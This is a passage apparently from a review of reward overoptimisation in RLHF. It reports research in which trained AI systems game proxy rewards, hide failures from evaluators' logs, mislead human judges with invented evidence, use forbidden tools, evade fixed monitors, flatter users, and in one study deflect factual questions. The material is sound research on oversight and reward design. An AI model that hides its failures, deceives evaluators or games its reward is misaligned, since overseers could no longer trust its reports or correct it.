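Those coefficients come from GPT-3 models, which are long out of date. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any n.

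That peak grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth with log M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Growth is slow under either logarithmic formula. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a ceiling from a model in which the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

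$$\text{gain} \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log M\}}$$

K is the policy's KL budget, σ is the spread in quality, and the formula omits a constant for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. When K is below log M, the policy stays too close to its starting point to use everything in the data, while movement beyond log M can't add true quality and may do harm. A sensible KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they don't show how well the rule works when designers train the policy.

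In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies from three model families. Gold reward levelled off, and 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Two equally accurate proxies produced different faults. Neither checked facts, but one favoured confident detail and the other displays of diligence. On 97% to 100% of test questions, policies trained on the first proxy invented details about things that don't exist, while those trained on the second deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it.

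Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model, but they still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold model. A correction for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

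### When a KL penalty helps

The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy near outputs that the reward model can score accurately. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked much like stopping the training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Limiting distance protects against large errors only if reaching them requires a large KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

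$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so one answer in a trillion has an error above 10,000. A new policy gives such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. This raises its average reward by more than 10, but its KL is only about 0.02. The KL is small because it depends on the logarithm of the billionfold increase in probability, about 21, multiplied by the new probability of one in a thousand. If the policy instead gave answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000, it would get the same gain with a KL of about 0.0003. If the chance of an error above x were e⁻ˣ, which is light-tailed, giving answers with errors above 10,000 one time in a thousand would take a KL of about 10.

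The theorem generalises the first case. If the initial policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and true quality is light-tailed, quality can end up no better than the initial policy's while the reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

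They also prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. The independence assumption is doubtful. Suppose a reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality, and those errors average zero and are light-tailed. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling answers, and true quality stops improving however high the score climbs.

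The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and add only about 0.02 to the average reward. Gao's experiments still showed overoptimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent, because the features that lead to undeserved reward also tend to make answers worse.

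Capping the reward rules out the catastrophic case, but it can also erase differences that matter. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Two definitions of a hackable reward

Researchers often call these failures reward hacking, and two formal definitions set very different standards for a safe proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they ever rank two policies in opposite orders:

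$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

J is the expected return under each reward function. For example, a robot's owner might value a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. It sometimes gives equal scores to outcomes the owner values differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

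That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic 60% of the time earns 0.6 under both reward functions. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time earns 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the owner's reward function, so the two functions rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives all policies the same value.

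"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concludes that designers must restrict the policies an agent can adopt, limit how hard it optimises, or give up optimising rewards. The paper concedes that its definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy reverses the true reward's ranking only for policies that training would never reach.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead ask whether optimisation leaves people worse off than before. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when cars drive normally. Self-driving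 cars that maximised average speed blocked the slip roads, which sped up motorway traffic but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

This definition leads to a guarantee. If r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the ratio of new to old probabilities, averaged over what the new policy does, minus one. With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the square-root term subtracts 0.6 from the proxy gain, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the proxy gain is below 0.6, the bound doesn't guarantee any true improvement.

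Chi-squared divergence rises much more than KL when a policy makes rare outputs more common. The policy that produced one-in-a-trillion errors one time in a thousand has a KL of 0.02 but a χ² of about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ². They also recommend comparing how often each policy reaches each situation, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment whose proxy overweights the cost of insulin, giving slightly less insulin at every step takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

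The median true rewards, with the best penalty strength for each method, were:

| Training | Language model | Diabetes treatment (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 |

For the language model, having a penalty mattered far more than the choice of penalty. The last two rows are equivalent in that case because the episode ends after one answer. In the diabetes simulation, penalising actions alone did worse than the base policy. It may also fail for language models that carry out long tasks, where early actions change the situations the model encounters later.

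### Ensembles, fresh labels and audits

If reward models make different errors, it is harder for a policy to exploit the errors of several at once. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data from different random starting points. As the reward, they used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-n, neither method showed any overoptimisation with up to 12,500 samples. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with single proxies, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With that share of wrong labels, a plain average still led to overoptimisation, because one proxy's very high score can raise the average.

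Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The ensembles reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results with mostly human judgements. Ensembles worked best when their members had also been pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text). On a summarisation task with best-of-n, these ensembles beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models.

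Even in the more varied ensembles, the models shared weaknesses. In one set of human comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. On another task, summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that averaging more models removes their independent errors but leaves any bias they share.

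Designers can also collect new labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, if each new reward model fails at the same rate as the last. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

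The benefit of updating the proxy can also be short-lived. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger model stood in for the expert, and a proxy learned to predict its scores. Each update realigned the proxy with the expert, but within 200 training steps the policy had overoptimised it again. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably more robust.

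Constrained optimisation sets a limit on the proxy score itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of a method that Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. Designers train without a KL penalty and note the proxy score at which the gold score starts to fall. They repeat this several times, then train the final policy to stay within the lowest proxy score they found. The method addresses overoptimisation directly, but designers must measure true quality often enough to find the turning point, and they must repeat the search for each new reward model.

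Spot checks need less measurement. Wang and colleagues tested audits that imposed fines on their policies. When the expected fine was the same, frequent audits with mild fines worked better than rare audits with severe ones. Random audits were as effective per audit as targeted ones, so designers may not need to know in advance which answers are suspect.

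## Approval from evaluators who cannot see or check the work

A reward model that perfectly predicts an evaluator's verdicts will still reward bad work if the evaluator approves of it by mistake. This can happen when the fault is hidden from the evaluator, or when the evaluator lacks the skill or time to find it. For example, a doctor who rates research summaries rarely has time to read the studies behind them, so she can give a summary with a wrong dosage the same approval as a correct one.

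More labels from the same doctor can reduce overoptimisation, but they would not help here because they would contain the same mistake. Flattery is also a different problem, because it can win approval even from an evaluator who sees everything.

### A hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a failure of the same method. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but instead it blocked the camera's view of the object so that it appeared to be holding it.

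The evaluators were watching a flat picture, in which a hand around an object looks much like a hand in front of one. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This was an easy case because once the researchers noticed the trick, they knew exactly what information the evaluators lacked.

The instructions for some raters in the main experiments included the line "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This is sensible, but it means the reward can't reflect anything off screen. For example, the standard rewards for the simulated robots penalise large torques (turning forces at the joints). Raters can't see torque in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties from the tasks.

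### Scoring what the evaluator believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of this failure. An attempt at a task is a sequence of states s with a true return G(s). The evaluator sees only some observations of it, O(s), such as a log file. From these she forms a belief B about what may have happened. When she compares two attempts, she tends to prefer the one with the higher expected return under her belief. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it learns this function instead of G:

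$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Here s′ stands for the sequences she considers possible. Averaging G over what a policy does gives J, which measures how good the policy is. Averaging G_obs gives J_obs, which measures how good it looks. The two are related by

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return, and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a truly optimal one:

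- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the optimal one, and E⁺ is higher.
- **Overjustification:** the policy is worse than the optimal one, and E⁻ is lower.

Overjustification is the less obvious of the two, because the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student spends the whole hour reporting on last week's work, though fifteen minutes would be enough, and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

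Their main theorem is that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above. The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs than the optimal policy but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both.

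The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, that the designers have unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the policy that looks best to the evaluators. The agent does not have to intend to deceive anyone, because training only has to favour whatever earned approval.

### Why a blank log pays

Suppose that a task succeeds 60% of the time, and that the evaluator gives +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. She sees only the agent's log. When the log is blank, she takes it for a success 80% of the time, so a blank log earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. The agent can't change its success rate, but it can change what it logs:

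| What the agent logs | Expected approval | True average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes and failures | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Successes only | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 | 0.2 |

Training therefore favours the blank log over the honest one, and a log of only the successes over both, although the work is no better. An agent with an honest log would have to succeed 80% of the time to earn 0.6 and 92% of the time to earn 0.84. Leaving out a line is probably much easier to learn than succeeding that often.

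The evaluator's errors explain the difference. When every log is blank, she overrates each failure by 1.6, which adds 0.64 to the average, and underrates each success by 0.4, which subtracts 0.24. The average is therefore 0.2 + 0.64 − 0.24 = 0.6.

If the evaluator knew that this agent left the log blank only after failures, she would give every blank log −1, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding its failures. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it is right on average, however little she sees. Real evaluators don't know the exact policy, and it keeps changing during training.

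General suspicion is a poor substitute for seeing or checking the work. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth +1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. Success is worth +10 and a visible failure −5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and I assume a hidden failure is worth −6.

If the log shows only the driver, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. A visible failure gives a total of −4, and she rates the driver-only log higher than that unless she is more than 83% sure that it hides a failure. If she is less sure, training favours suppressing the errors.

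Above this threshold, a different problem called overjustification can appear. Suppose that the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, and that the evaluator is 90% sure a failure has been hidden when the log is silent. The agent does best to install the driver and stop, for a true return of 1. But the evaluator thinks stopping is probably a cover-up and scores it −4.4. She scores attempting the installation in full view at −2.5, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail.

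### When knowing the evaluator's limits is not enough

If designers knew the evaluator's belief B, they could try to correct for what she can't see by looking for a return function that explains her choices given B. But Lang and colleagues show that several functions may explain those choices equally well, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of B.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, the designers can infer only their average value from her choices. Her choices fit a reward of 10 for each case, but they fit equally well a reward of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors suppressed. An agent trained on the second pair of rewards would suppress errors, even though the designers had modelled the evaluator perfectly.

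In general, adding a function D to the true return leaves all her choices unchanged if D averages to zero under her belief for every observation she could make:

$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, D(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o$$

D must also be a return that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such D the ambiguity. This ambiguity can change which policy is best, unlike potential-based shaping, which changes the reward but not the best policy.

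Sometimes D = 0 is the only solution. Her choices then determine the return up to a constant, and small errors in the designers' model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four. Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained.

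For real tasks, designers would have to work out what evaluators believe, and nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a version in which the evaluator's beliefs concern features of what happened. Training needs only the beliefs about particular observations, so designers don't have to store a huge table covering every possible observation, but they still need a good model of the evaluator.

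### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the failure in language models, with real people as judges. They used two tasks:

- **QuALITY:** questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), each with two possible answers. The model picked an answer and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, had the passage and three minutes per question.
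- **APPS:** programming problems. The 10 evaluators were students with experience in Python. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

For QuALITY, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model and another with a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots. For APPS, a program earned reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This rule imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

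Each evaluation covered 250 questions, with answers from before and after RLHF. Correctness barely changed, but the evaluators' judgements did:

| | QuALITY, task reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

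In the first column, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote, but 26.8% of the full set of tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and evaluators could easily find its error.

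### Objections to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original paper's code and argued that the training was unrealistic. During training on QuALITY, the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were then impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the language model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

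They then switched to a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again cut the passages short and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, reward did not rise while accuracy fell, as had happened in the original experiment, so the missing text alone does not explain that pattern.

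Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward model on QuALITY and did not repeat the human evaluations. On APPS, they found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on APPS.

Another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who point out that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

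The critique rightly rejects the claim that ordinary RLHF produced these results, since a competent developer would not train a model to answer questions about text it can't see. But the QuALITY experiment is still informative about evaluators who can't check the work. The reward came from a judge with no access to the facts, and the arguments that scored highly also misled people who could read the passage. The size of the effect in a well-built system is still unknown. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

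Later experiments had similar results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. Misleading language also became more common. On questions meant to test political neutrality, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8% and unverified claims by 4.2%.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small recent models as agents and rewarded them for visible results. The agents had access to forbidden tools that made success easier, and the reward ignored how they had succeeded. On some tasks, rule-breaking rose from almost nothing to nearly 100%. Because the reward came from automatic scoring, the experiment shows how strong the incentive to break rules is, but not how often a person would have missed the violations.

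### More information and more time

Evaluators can be given more time and help, and extra information can improve their judgments. *ContextRL* (2026) gave AI judges wrong answers that had previously passed as correct, and the judges caught more of them when they had more reference material. It also mixed such answers into training data, in proportions of up to 30%, and as the proportion rose, the trained model got worse on most benchmarks, especially those that test reasoning.

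Extra time for research helps evaluators less reliably. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Structured research guidance from GPT-4 did not help overall.

In their other study, 192 people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that their AI adviser was usually but not always right. Talking to it raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, still below the adviser's own 75%. They would have done better by accepting every answer it gave, but an evaluator who does that supplies no independent check.

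Participants answered correctly in 72 cases where the adviser's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several questions, or both. In another 20, the adviser changed its answer to the right one during the conversation.

### Critics and debates

Seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the adviser was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. Debate builds on this idea by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. It is meant to make false claims easier to spot, because a capable opponent can point them out.

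*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they still got more than four questions in ten wrong. Their accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was not statistically significant. A single adviser arguing for one answer brought no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

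Weaker AI judges did not improve in that experiment. But in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for human judges. So AI judges may do well on some subjects and still be unsafe replacements for people on others.

An AI critic that points out flaws is a simpler aid than a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews evidence that such critics help people find flaws in summaries and code, but also report flaws that aren't there. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system. In all four games, oversight became less likely to succeed as the supervised system grew stronger.

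The blank log shows what a critic has to get right. Suppose that the agent logs only its successes, and that a critic exposes a hidden failure with probability d. If an exposed failure earns −1, the same as an honestly reported one, hiding still pays whenever d is below 1. The agent loses nothing when the critic catches it and gains when the critic doesn't. The designers therefore need an extra penalty, k, for hiding. If the critic also wrongly accuses honest work with probability f, honesty pays better only when

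$$k > \frac{1.6\,(1-d)}{d-f}$$

The 1.6 is the difference between the reward for a blank log (0.6) and the reward for a reported failure (−1). With d = 0.8 and no false accusations (f = 0), a penalty of just over 0.4 is enough. If f is 0.7 and d is still 0.8, the penalty has to exceed 3.2, and honest agents will often be penalized. If the critic accuses honest work as often as dishonest work, no penalty is large enough.

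The value of d can also fall during training. Li and colleagues found that agents trained against a fixed monitor at first became less deceptive, then learned forms of deception that the monitor missed. The researchers got better results with a critic that kept training alongside the agent, read the full record of its actions and had to cite evidence. A separate model checked each accusation before the agent was penalized. Rule-breaking fell to almost nothing on the tasks with forbidden tools, even when the critic was weaker than the agent. Their guarantee holds only if the checker's errors are small enough that true accusations still score better than false ones. When the researchers removed some of the checker's safeguards, its errors exceeded that limit and the agents went back to breaking the rules almost every time.

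## Approval from users who are pleased: sycophancy and manipulation

Some evaluators approve of bad answers that they could easily have recognised as bad. Suppose a doctor who rates research summaries has prescribed the same drug for years, and a new trial finds that it doesn't work. One summary reports this plainly, while another focuses on the few patients who improved and calls the results encouraging. The doctor has the trial report and could tell which summary is fairer, but she approves the encouraging one because she enjoys it more.

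Nobody has hidden anything from her, so more information may not change her rating. An assistant trained on ratings like hers will learn sycophancy, telling people what they like to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

### Testing for sycophancy

Agreeing with a user is not sycophantic if the user is right. Tests therefore keep the question the same and change only what the user says about it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran four such tests on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta:

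- **Biased feedback:** The user asks for comments on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem. The assistants were more positive if the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative if the user disliked it.
- **Challenged answers:** The assistant answers correctly, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
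- **Suggested answers:** The user proposes a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. This reduced accuracy by up to 27%.
- **Repeated mistakes:** The user asks about a famous poem but names the wrong poet. The assistants often went along with the mistake, even though they could identify the real poet when asked.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 newer models on 3,298 messages and counted agreement as a failure only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification. The failure rate ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so sycophancy is not inevitable in language models.

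Personal advice is harder to test because it has no agreed correct answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but 11 AI models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average.

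### What people's comparisons reward

Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback encourages sycophancy by analysing 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer people had chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

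"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used the reward model that trained Claude 2 to score answers to 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

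People also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes came partly from being unable to check the answers and are weaker evidence that flattery sways evaluators.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three datasets of human comparisons. In the Anthropic data, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which was built to capture diverse values across five countries.

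Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena data and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. How designers recruit and instruct evaluators may therefore matter a great deal.

### How training amplifies a small bias

A weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens:

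1. Take a question in which the user states a false belief. Before training, the model agrees with probability p and otherwise corrects the user.
2. Because ideal training with a KL penalty reweights answers by e^(r/β), the odds of agreeing become

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}$$

3. Agreement becomes more common if the second fraction is above 1. When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, this happens if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.
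4. This difference in reward comes from the annotators. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes their choices exactly, it equals the average log-odds of their choosing an agreeing answer over a correction.

Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, whichever two answers they compare. Agreeing answers then score ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 higher. If the model agreed 20% of the time before training, it will agree 23% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.1 and 93% at β = 0.05. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief before training would change much less.

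Training can make agreement rarer even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose it wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is outstanding. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so training makes agreement rarer.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers averaged a higher score than corrections on roughly 30–40% of questions. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

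This may help to explain why, in Sharma's results, best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy while reinforcement learning increased others. The overall effect depends on which questions and answers the training includes.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 cancels the bias exactly and returns agreement to 20%. They prove that their penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy. The method needs a detector that can recognise agreement, including agreement conveyed by framing or omission, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. It also doesn't reduce agreement below the original 20%.

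The sycophancy a model has before preference training may matter more than the increase during it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One model's largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that used rewards a program could verify.

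These results count against the common view that RLHF is the main source of sycophancy. Human approval could still be partly responsible, because larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers used in the earlier stage. Sharma and colleagues also point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, whatever its origin.

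Using an AI evaluator may not remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness, and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. After 1,000 training steps, models graded on these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models graded on the opposite values. The difference was small but grew throughout training. With randomly chosen values, the effect varied in direction.

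### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

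A small change in weighting can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.5 higher than corrections. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.5, the total favours corrections by 0.05. If its weight is 0.7, the total favours agreement by 0.05. (OpenAI has not published the real numbers.)

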